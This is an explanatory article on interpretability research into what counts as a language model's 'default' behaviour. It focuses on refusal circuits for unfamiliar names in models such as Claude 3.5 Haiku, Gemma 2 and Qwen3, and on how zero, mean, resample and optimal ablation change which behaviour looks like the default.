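# What makes an output a neural network's "default": ablation baselines, bias terms and resting states

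## What "default" can mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network's *default* is the output or internal state it has unless something changes it. The word is common in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and there it mostly concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. Researchers have applied it to a model's refusals, the language it writes in and the character it presents to users. They do not share a definition, and a finding that supports one use of the word can have no bearing on another or even count against it.

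Refusals illustrate the difficulty. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, replies "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and names no sport. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation behind both replies and concluded that the model declines by default and answers only when recognition of the name suppresses the refusal. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says that "refusal to answer is the default behavior".

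A doorbell is silent by default because a spring holds its circuit open until someone presses the button. A language model has no comparable mechanism; it computes refusals and answers through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, and it computes nothing between questions. Its output also depends on how the text is formatted. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the bare words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the markers that set out a conversation between a user and an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball". Both this guess and the refusal could arguably count as the network's response to Michael Batkin's name when nothing interferes.

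### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process the information within a position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after n layers as a sum:

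hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step between layers. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to the total.

Inside an MLP layer the standard computation is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The *bias terms* b₁ and b₂ are learned constants that the layer adds regardless of the input. Some of what the layer writes into the stream may therefore be independent of the text.

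After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into *logits*, one raw score for each token that could come next. It then turns these scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Haiku learned in training to open its refusals with a standard phrase, "I apologize", so the logit of "I" at the start of the reply is a fair proxy for the decision to refuse.

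### Features, attribution and ablation

Individual neurons are poor units for explaining such a choice, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers mostly work with *features* instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that is active on inputs sharing some recognisable property, such as containing an athlete's name. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary, a simpler second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. A *transcoder* is a dictionary that replaces the MLP layers and rewrites their computation in terms of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, that their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study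 a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs agree exactly, although the computation that produces the output may still differ.

With the transcoder in place, they draw an *attribution graph* for the prompt. An edge in the graph gives the direct contribution of one active feature to a later feature or to a logit, and its size is the activation of the source multiplied by a weight:

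contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target

A source with activation 3 and weight −2 contributes −6. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold. A source is *excitatory* if the target's activity rises as the source's does, and *inhibitory* if the target's activity falls. A feature with zero activation contributes nothing and has no edge, so the graph measures every contribution from a *baseline*, or reference value, of zero activity.

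Attribution describes one run of the network, while *ablation* needs another run, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation with another value and observes what the network does without the information the component carried. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input from that set (resample ablation). The choice of replacement matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, with no reason to expect it to be a neutral state.

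### Five senses of the word

In the simplest, statistical sense, a network's default is its most frequent output over a class of inputs, or its *frequency default*. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. It gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, and declined 147 times. It attempted 81% of the questions, so attempting an answer is its frequency default on this set. All the refusals came on the 488 questions about matters later than its training data, many of which Kazei had written to provoke refusals. Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta, declined 475 of the 487 later questions that it failed to answer correctly. A frequency default therefore depends on both the network and the *reference class*, the set of inputs over which outputs are counted, and a different mix of questions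 can reverse it without any change in the network.

A *removal default* is the output that remains after someone takes away a component or part of the input. Ablating a component means replacing its value, so the result holds for a particular replacement, and it is stronger evidence if it stays the same when the replacement changes from zero to the mean or to a resampled value. The input can't be removed completely either, because the network needs some input to run. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) came close to an empty input by giving sixteen models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually,", and leaving out the conversation formatting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases, while the most common category for the Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. With the conversation formatting restored, the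 models often asked the user what they wanted to discuss, so removing only the topic often gave a different default from removing both the topic and the formatting.

Studies of a model's character remove much less. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to capture the "default persona" of three models. They collected answers to 240 questions, once with no instruction about which character to play and four times with a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself", then averaged the internal activations over the answers. This default still includes everything the developers trained into the model to make it behave as an assistant.

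The claim about Haiku involves another kind of default. The features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" receive excitatory input from features that are active on conversations in general, and inhibitory input when the name is familiar. This is a *driven default*, a state that the network drives on nearly all inputs of a class and that is absent only where something suppresses it. The state need not appear often. If users asked only about famous athletes, the model might hardly ever decline, but the "can't answer" features would still receive excitatory input on every question.

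Two findings together would support a driven default. The drive must be present across the class, not only on the few prompts that someone traced, and lifting the suppression must bring the state back on an input where it is absent. The second finding depends on the size of the experimenter's edit. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, warn that an edit can force a feature far outside its values on ordinary text, where it may work through pathways the network does not normally use. They prefer to copy values between matched prompts. The experimenter takes a feature's value on a question about an unknown name, installs it in the same question about a known name, and measures how much of the natural difference in refusals carries over. Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 70% of those about unknown ones. If the installed value raises the first figure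 to 25%, the feature has carried 15 of the 60 percentage points, or a quarter of the difference. The reverse swap, from known to unknown, measures how far refusals depend on the feature.

A fourth sense of "default" is close to one used by linguists. In the pair "lion" and "lioness", the ordinary form is "lion", which is unmarked because it has no added ending. By analogy, a network's *unmarked default* is the state for which it has no dedicated feature. The test is to search a dictionary of the network's features for one. In a dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found one that produces the typical opening of a refusal. It was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. The search found no general marker of wrong answers, only features for topics, phrasing and format. Kazei concludes that attempting an answer is this model's default and declining is "the marked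 state". The evidence is limited to one dictionary at one layer, which captures about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed a marker.

Kazei presents this result as the inverse of the one for Haiku. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the two results rest partly on different tests. Haiku has dedicated "can't answer" features, so declining is a marked state there too, but it is still the driven default. Kazei's observation that Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about the period after its training data is more relevant, because it suggests that refusal in this model needs a trigger, which would set it apart from Haiku.

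The last sense, which fits the doorbell, is a *resting default*, the state that a system settles into or stays in when it receives no input. Researchers can test for one by withholding input, waiting, and then disturbing the system to see whether it returns to that state. Brains can be tested this way because they remain active without outside stimulus. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes this spontaneous activity as structured, not random. A single pass through a transformer can't be tested this way because it ends after a fixed number of layers from tokens to logits, and without tokens there is no state to observe. An almost empty prompt is still an input, so the text that follows it shows a removal default.

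### How the senses can disagree

The lamp in a refrigerator is simple enough to test against all five. The closed door presses a button that breaks the lamp's circuit. When the door opens, a spring pushes the button out and the lamp lights.

The lamp's frequency default is dark, because it is dark for nearly the whole day. Its unmarked default is also dark if we judge by which parts carry current, since the lamp's circuit carries current only when the lamp is lit and no circuit carries current only when it is dark. The driven default is lit, because power is always available and only the door keeps the lamp from lighting. The switch's resting default is also lit, because the spring closes the circuit when nothing presses the button. The removal default depends on which part is removed, since the lamp shines without the door but stays dark without the power supply.

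Anyone who knows the lamp's wiring knows how it works, so the disagreement is only about the word "default". An engineer who called the lamp "off by default" would have to say which of these facts they meant. With a language model, the mechanism is itself uncertain, so people can easily mistake a disagreement about the mechanism for one about the word, or the reverse.

### A toy model

A network small enough to write on one line keeps the two apart. The toy model receives a question about a person and computes a single score for declining:

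D = 2 − 5k

In the equation D = 2 − 5k, k is 1 if the model recognises the name and 0 if it does not. The model adds the constant 2 for every question and gives recognition a weight of −5. It declines when D is above zero and otherwise answers, so it declines for an unknown name (D = 2) and answers for a known one (D = −3).

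## The evidence that some models decline to answer by default

Lindsey and colleagues describe a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku much like the toy model's, except that the steady push towards declining comes from features that are active in almost any conversation rather than from a constant. Researchers studying smaller models have reported mixed results, and in one of those models attempting an answer looks like the default.

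### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began their tracing with the question about Michael Batkin's sport. They drew an attribution graph for "I", the first token of the apology, and found two competing groups of features. Sport features raised the logits of the names of sports, while "can't answer" features raised the logit of "I" and had the larger effect on this prompt. The "can't answer" features are also active in other contexts where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to reply.

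Part of the excitatory input to the "can't answer" features came directly from the general conversation features and didn't depend on anything about Batkin. The rest came from "unknown name" features, which the tokens of the name had activated along with a general feature for first names. From this, Lindsey and colleagues infer two defaults, one nested in the other: the model initially treats a question as one it can't answer, and it treats any name as unfamiliar until there is evidence otherwise.

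For the question about Michael Jordan, the researchers traced backwards from the "can't answer" features, all of which were inactive or less active than they had been for Batkin. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. General sport features and a pathway that depends on Jordan both supported the answer "Basketball".

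Two other prompts asked the model to name a paper by a particular researcher. When the researcher was Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with excitatory input from assistant-related features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active.

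When asked about Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the fact the user wanted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore leave open whether the circuit reflects real awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

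The four replies alone do not show that declining is the default. A model that attempted every question unless something signalled an unfamiliar name would also have answered about Jordan, declined to answer about Batkin and Batson, and made something up about Karpathy. The case for a driven default depends on the graphs and on the results of editing the features.

### Edits to the circuit

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a sport, such as chess, seemingly at random. Anthropic reports that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features has the same result. On the Batson question, the effect grew as the researchers activated the "known answer" features more strongly, until the model made up a paper.

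Edits in the opposite direction matter more for the default claim because they test whether refusal returns when its suppression is removed. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty but aren't apologies. The result was clearer on the Karpathy question, where inhibiting the same features more strongly made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

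The strength of this evidence depends on what "inhibit" means. In their introductory example, Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. If they did the same for Karpathy, the edit removed the suppression and also pushed the target up. With a weight of −2, for example, a source contributes −6 at an activation of 3 and +6 at −3. A refusal that appears only at negative values may result partly from this extra push, and would then be weaker evidence that a refusal was being suppressed in the unedited model.

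Lindsey and colleagues report that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal. This is consistent with the proposed circuit, because the features for Jordan would still have been suppressing the "can't answer" group, but it suggests that unfamiliarity with the name plays a smaller part than the diagram implies. They also needed edits that were large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, and conclude that the features they found capture only part of the mechanism.

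It is also unclear whether every question put to the assistant excites the "can't answer" features. The direct connection from the conversation features suggests that it does, but the evidence is a handful of graphs. Lindsey and colleagues checked a different feature, in a model with a hidden goal, on 100 short conversations and found it active in all of them. A similar check on the "can't answer" features would have to measure the input they receive as well as whether they are active, because they would be suppressed on many questions. The selection of cases adds to the uncertainty, because the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to show how common they are.

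### Limits on the scope of the default

The same model guesses "Pickleball" when it receives only the opening of a sentence about Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues consider this reasonable for a system that learned to continue text, since a sentence that begins that way nearly always goes on to name a sport. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (*pretraining*), then turn the resulting *base model* into an assistant (*post-training*). On this account, pretraining leads the model to make up a sport, and post-training adds a circuit that prevents this when the model speaks as the assistant.

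Haiku's responses to the two prompts fit the proposed circuit, because bare text should leave the conversation features inactive and so remove much of the push towards declining. However, the comparison is not clean, because one prompt is a question and the other is a sentence to finish, so the wording changed along with the format. The pair does show that any statement about Haiku's default needs a reference class, which here is questions in conversations.

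The default also applies only to factual questions. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, but refusals of harmful requests seem to need a trigger. In the graph for a request to make a bomb, features for bombs and for making things activated features for dangerous requests, which led to the refusal. The two kinds of refusal probably share some mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that, in six models, both kinds shift the residual stream in similar directions and differ mainly in later layers. A model could still decline factual questions by default and refuse harmful requests only when triggered.

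### The earlier finding in Gemma 2

Before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2, a family of Google models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They tested what the models could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

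They then searched dictionaries for every layer, scoring each feature by how selective it was:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

The reverse subtraction gives the score for unfamiliarity. They kept the features with the highest scores in their weakest category, to exclude features specific to one category, such as famous films. One of the two features they selected is active on "Michael Jordan" and the other on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguish *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

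To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model ran, a method called *steering*. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering with the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, while steering with the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly. When they separately altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

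Ferrando and colleagues argue that post-training reused a recognition mechanism that already existed in the base model. They do not trace what drives the unknown-name feature, and they never call refusal a default in their main text. Kazei nevertheless cites them for the view that Gemma 2 declines by default and that features for known names suppress the refusal. The experiments give this view only modest support. Their strongest result is that a feature for unfamiliar names raises refusals, which could happen as easily in a model that answers unless something triggers a refusal as in one that declines unless something suppresses it.

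In another test, they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for names it did not know, which suggests that it does not generally presume a name is unfamiliar.

Che and Li repeated the steering of the unknown-name feature on 400 questions and confirmed that it raises refusals, from 33.0% to 79.0%, but the edit pushed the feature far outside its ordinary range. When they set the feature at the name's last token to a high but natural value, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Setting it at the same token beyond any value they had observed raised refusals by 12 points. Swapping values between matched questions also had a small effect. Giving a question about a known name the unknown-name feature's value from a question about an unknown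 name produced 12% of the natural difference in refusals. The figure for the known-name feature was 5%.

Single features may be too narrow to determine whether a model refuses. Che and Li therefore also swapped values along the direction of the average difference between known and unknown names, which combines many features. The two models they tested behaved in opposite ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the "unknown" value in questions about known names reproduced 89% of the natural difference in refusals, but installing the "known" value in questions about unknown names removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%.

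A driven default predicts that refusals return when a familiar name loses its "known" value. Llama 3.1 8B fits this prediction (89%), but Gemma 2 2B does not (7%). Moving away from "known" along this direction is the same edit as moving towards "unknown", so the 89% could mean either that the edit removed something suppressing refusal or that it added something that triggers refusal. The 7% is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either account, although other parts of the network may have compensated for the edit, as Che and Li point out.

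### The opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei reached the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-1.7B, which attempted most of the benchmark's 784 questions but answered only 30% correctly. Of these questions, 143 are about well-known facts from before the model's *training cutoff* (the date its training data ends), 153 are about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and the rest are about later events. The obscure group is the most relevant to the default claim because its answers were probably in the training data but the model was likely to miss them. The model got 102 of these 153 questions wrong and declined none. For instance, it confidently named the wrong person when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

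These errors look like the behaviour of a model that attempts whatever it is asked. But they could also have the same explanation as the Karpathy case. The Academy Awards are familiar even if the winner in a given year is not, and that familiarity might have suppressed a refusal. This explanation fits less well with results on PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about little-known people and works. Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7% of those questions, and we would expect many more refusals if the model refused by default and unfamiliar names left that default in place.

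In Kazei's own benchmark, the model declined only questions about later events. Nearly every question in that group mentions a year, and the refusals almost always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei infers that the date triggers the refusal. If so, the trigger is unreliable, because the model still attempted 70% of the questions about later events. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because by the benchmark's own dates, 107 questions in the later group have answers from before its stated cutoff.

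Kazei then steered the model along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, changing the state once, just before the first token of the reply. Each test used 30 questions. A strong push away from refusal turned 77% of the original refusals into wrong answers and left 17% as refusals. The same push left 93% of the originally correct answers correct. Pushing wrong answers towards refusal changed how nearly all of them began, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model opened with words like "As of" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, produced refusals at about the same rate. For this model, the direction seems to control the opening phrase, after which the model can still either answer or refuse.

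The first of these results shows that the model attempts an answer when its refusal mechanism is removed. Haiku does too, naming a sport once researchers inhibit its "can't answer" features, so this result does not distinguish the two models. Researchers could distinguish them by removing the signs that an answer is available and checking whether refusal returns, but Kazei did not run that experiment.

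The search for a feature that marks wrong answers was limited not only by the dictionary's incomplete coverage but also because the dictionary came from the base model, while the answers came from the post-trained version. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, which suggests that such dictionaries can miss what post-training adds. Kazei's dictionary did contain a feature for the opening of a refusal, but it could still have missed one that marks wrong answers.

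### Detecting an invented name without declining

Both the default account and the trigger account assume that whether a model recognizes a name affects whether it declines to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues tested that assumption on Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026). They wrote 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier applied to the residual stream could tell the two sets apart perfectly from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about things that do not exist.

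They then computed a direction for "invented" by subtracting the average activation on real questions from the average on invented ones:

d = mean(activations on invented names) − mean(activations on real names)

Galeone and colleagues found that adding d led to fewer refusals and more made-up answers, although d makes the state look more like the state for an invented name, which one would expect to cause more refusals. They also found that d is nearly perpendicular to a direction that promotes the opening words of refusals. The cosine between the two was −0.06, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02.

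This result is striking, but a difference of averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, and Galeone and colleagues note that d seems to reflect the structure of the prompts more than the behaviour. They built a second direction from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" with confident ones like "The", so it is less surprising that this one made the model more cautious. It reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% without causing refusals of real questions. The unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in the same model also raises refusals when strongly increased. Gemma 2 2B therefore has several directions that detect unfamiliar names, with different and even opposite effects on refusal, so a signal that identifies unfamiliar names need not be the one that leads the model to decline.

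### Differences between models

The studies used different questions, but together they show how widely refusal rates vary. The table gives rates without any steering.

| Model | Questions | Declined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Names the model does not know | 33% | Che and Li |
| Gemma 2 2B | Obviously invented names | 40% | Galeone and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Plausible inventions, such as a fictional treaty | 13% | Galeone and colleagues |
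| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Invented names | 40% | Galeone and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Invented names | 100% | Galeone and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Later events it failed to answer correctly | 37% | Kazei |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Later events it failed to answer correctly | 97.5% | Kazei |
| Qwen3-1.7B | PopQA | 1.7% | Kazei |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 62.9% | Kazei |

Gemma 2 2B declined three times as often when an invented name sounded made up as when it sounded plausible. The topic can matter as much. Ferrando and colleagues had to exclude basketball players from one analysis because an earlier Gemma model declined nearly every question about them. Within each set of questions, however, the Llama models declined far more often than the other models.

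Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku as a model that declines by default. Its refusal rates are consistent with that, but nobody has shown that its refusals have the same cause as Haiku's. Kazei tried to push the model away from refusal, but this changed only 3 of 15 replies, at a strength that took its internal state well outside the normal range. Galeone and colleagues had more success with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which they steered into inventing answers to 80% of a small set of made-up questions without damaging its answers to real ones. That shows its refusals can be overcome, but not whether a standing push or a trigger causes them.

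According to Kazei, post-training probably determines which default a model has. The developers of Llama 3 describe finding questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and training it to decline them, and Kazei finds no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Gemma may differ from Llama 3 only in degree, because Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as recommending training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce made-up answers. The models also differ in pretraining and design, and Kazei acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from those of post-training. Kazei proposes varying post-training within one model family.

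Comparisons of base and chat models offer some indirect support. Galeone and colleagues projected activations onto their direction built from cautious and confident words. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, real names lay further towards the cautious end than invented ones. After post-training, invented names lay further towards that end, although the angle between this direction and the refusal direction had barely changed (the cosine was 0.1197 before and 0.1200 after). Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model and then used them to change the chat model's refusals. It seems likely that a model learns to recognise names in pretraining and that post-training determines how recognition affects refusals. Neither group varied the post-training to see whether the default changed.

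### The senses of "default" that each study tested

Of these studies, only Lindsey and colleagues' directly investigated a driven default. They found a drive towards declining on the prompts they traced, and in the Karpathy case they brought a refusal back by inhibiting the features that suppressed it. They did not measure the drive across a broad sample of questions. Che and Li's swaps are also relevant to this sense of default because they test whether a change in recognition brings refusals back, but they cannot distinguish a refusal that is no longer suppressed from one that is newly triggered.

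Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights of Gemma 2 can serve as a test of the removal default, though they did not set out to test a default. After the edit, the model mostly attempted to answer. Kazei tested three senses in Qwen3-1.7B: the frequency default by counting replies, the unmarked default by searching the dictionary, and the removal default by steering away from refusal. All three tests favoured attempting an answer. Kazei's case for Llama 3.2 3B rests almost entirely on frequency. Galeone and colleagues also use "default" for the more frequent behaviour, and their steering experiments test control over refusals but do not show what normally produces them. None of these studies tested a resting default.

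The reports on Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B could therefore both be correct even if the two models were more alike internally than their labels suggest. To test whether Qwen3-1.7B declines by default in the sense claimed for Haiku, a researcher would need to take questions it answers and measure whether the features behind its refusals receive an excitatory input that other features cancel. If those features receive no such input on ordinary questions, Qwen3-1.7B does not decline by default in that sense.

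## What replaces a component when it is switched off

To test whether recognising a name suppresses refusals, a researcher can ablate the activations that represent recognition and see whether the model declines to answer. The value that replaces those activations can change which behaviour looks like the default, even with the same network and questions.

### Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation

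Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the common methods in a shared notation. Let A(x) be the value of component A when the network runs on input x, and let a be the value that replaces it. The methods differ in how they set a:

- Zero: a = 0
- Mean: a = the average of A(X) over the inputs X in the reference class
- Resample: a = A(X′), where X′ is an input drawn at random from the reference class
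- Counterfactual: a = A(x̃), where x̃ is a prompt matched to x

Zero ablation comes closest to literally removing a component. The residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds zero to it has the same effect as a missing one. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this fact to cut GPT-2 Small down to the parts it needs for one task. They also warn that the usual methods for finding those parts are a poor guide to what can be deleted. Deleting everything those methods leave out has disastrous results, probably because the remaining parts relied on something the deleted ones supplied.

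The weakness of zero ablation is that the network was not trained to work without the component. If a component's output is always far from zero, the later layers' response to a zero may have little to do with the component's normal role. Features from a dictionary are a partial exception, since most of them are inactive on most text and zero is an ordinary value for them. But zero is not necessarily neutral, even for these features. When the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are at zero, the later layers receive the same signal from them as they do for an unfamiliar name.

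Mean ablation keeps a component near its usual range. It removes what varies across the reference class and preserves what is constant. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that this amounts to replacing the component with a bias term. According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best constant to use when the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the researcher measures error as squared distance. Language models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor replacement. It may even be a value the component never takes, such as 0.5 for a component that is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half.

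A mean also depends on the inputs it is averaged over. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols and searched for the neurons it needs for each operation, such as copying or reversing. When they tested one operation's neurons on another operation, they held all the remaining neurons at their averages for the first operation. Testing the copying neurons on reversal therefore shows what the network does when the other neurons are in a typical copying state rather than switched off.

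A mean computed separately for each position can also come from too few prompts. Li and Janson's prompts differed in length, so at a position that only the longest prompt reached, the mean would be that prompt's own value. They avoided this by pooling the late positions.

Resampling always uses a value that the component takes on some input, but because that input is unrelated to the current one, the value may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. The result also varies from draw to draw, so the researcher has to report a distribution or an average.

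Counterfactual ablation reduces the clash by taking the value from a nearly identical prompt. Che and Li's swaps between questions about known and unknown names are an example. The method works well for narrow tasks, but researchers must design a new way to match prompts for each task, and broad behaviours may have no suitable match. The replacement also retains some information about the original input, because the two prompts share most of their words. Li and Janson therefore call counterfactual ablation *partial*, in contrast to *total* ablations such as zero, mean and resample ablation, where the replacement does not depend on the input.

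### Deletion, spoofing and optimal ablation

An ablation can damage a network's output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

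Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were deleted, a sensible response would be to give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component were spoofed with its value for the other input, the classifier would give the wrong label a probability of 1. The usual measure of damage is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Here it is log 2, or about 0.69, after deletion and infinite after spoofing.

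The false value in this example is an ordinary one for the component, so keeping activations within their normal range does not prevent spoofing. Nearly any edit also creates a combination of values that the network would never produce by itself, because a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of other neurons in its layer. Li and Janson count such a combination as spoofing only if it affects the later computation.

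The distinction matters for claims about whether refusal is a model's default. If an edit removes all information about whether the model knows a name, its response, whether it declines or guesses, could arguably be called its default. But if the edit inserts a false signal that the name is unfamiliar, the result only shows how the model treats unfamiliar names.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

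a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with A set to a, original output)

L is the loss, here the KL divergence, and the average is over the inputs of the chosen task. There is no formula for a*, so the optimization starts from the mean and improves it in small steps.

No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the component with a*, the constant that gives the lowest loss. Resampling, for example, uses a different value on each run, chosen independently of the input, so its average loss is an average of the losses those values would cause as constants. That average cannot be lower than the loss from a*. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum is due to spoofing, since a* gives the network no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

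### The toy model under each ablation

In the toy model, D = 2 − 5k, where k is 1 for a recognised name and 0 for any other. The table shows the effect of ablating k on two sets of questions, the first with 80% of names recognised and the second with 20%.

| Replacement for k | 80% known names | 20% known names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | D = 2: declines | D = 2: declines |
| Mean | D = −2: answers | D = 1: declines |
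| Resample | D = −3 four times in five, otherwise D = 2 | D = 2 four times in five, otherwise D = −3 |
| Counterfactual | Reverses every decision | Reverses every decision |
| Optimal | D ≈ −1.3: mostly answers | D ≈ 0.9: mostly declines |

With k at zero, declining looks like the default for any mix of questions. But zero is also the value of k for an unknown name, so the edit makes the model treat every name as unknown, which is a case of spoofing. The result also depends on how the model stores the information. A model that recorded unfamiliarity instead, as u = 1 − k, and computed D = −3 + 5u would make the same decisions on every question. Zeroing u gives D = −3, so the same test on this model would suggest that it answers by default.

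Mean ablation sets k to the share of names that the model recognises. The model's apparent default changes when this share crosses 0.4, where D is zero. A researcher could therefore reverse the default by adding famous athletes to the questions.

Resampling gives no single default, because the model's outputs follow the proportions of the reference class. If 80% of the names in that class are known, the model answers 80% of the time and declines otherwise, whoever the question is about. The average of D is −2, as it is under mean ablation, but no individual run has a D of −2.

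Counterfactual ablation replaces the value of k in a question about a known name with its value from a question about an unknown name, and vice versa. Every decision changes, which shows that recognition controls whether the model answers, but not which behaviour is the default. Calling one of the two prompts neutral would amount to choosing the default in advance.

Optimal ablation needs probabilities, so suppose that the model declines with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ) instead of switching at zero. It declines 88% of the time for an unknown name and 5% of the time for a known one. The KL divergence is lowest when the ablated model declines at the average rate for the whole set. That rate is 21% when 80% of the names are known and 71% when 20% are known, so the best constants are k ≈ 0.66 and k ≈ 0.22 respectively. The verdict again depends on the mix of questions, but now flips at about 46%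 known names.

### How much the choice matters in GPT-2

Li and Janson measured these differences in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP layers in turn and recorded how much its predictions changed.

For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. By Li and Janson's definitions, most of the effect the older methods measured for a typical component was therefore spoofing.

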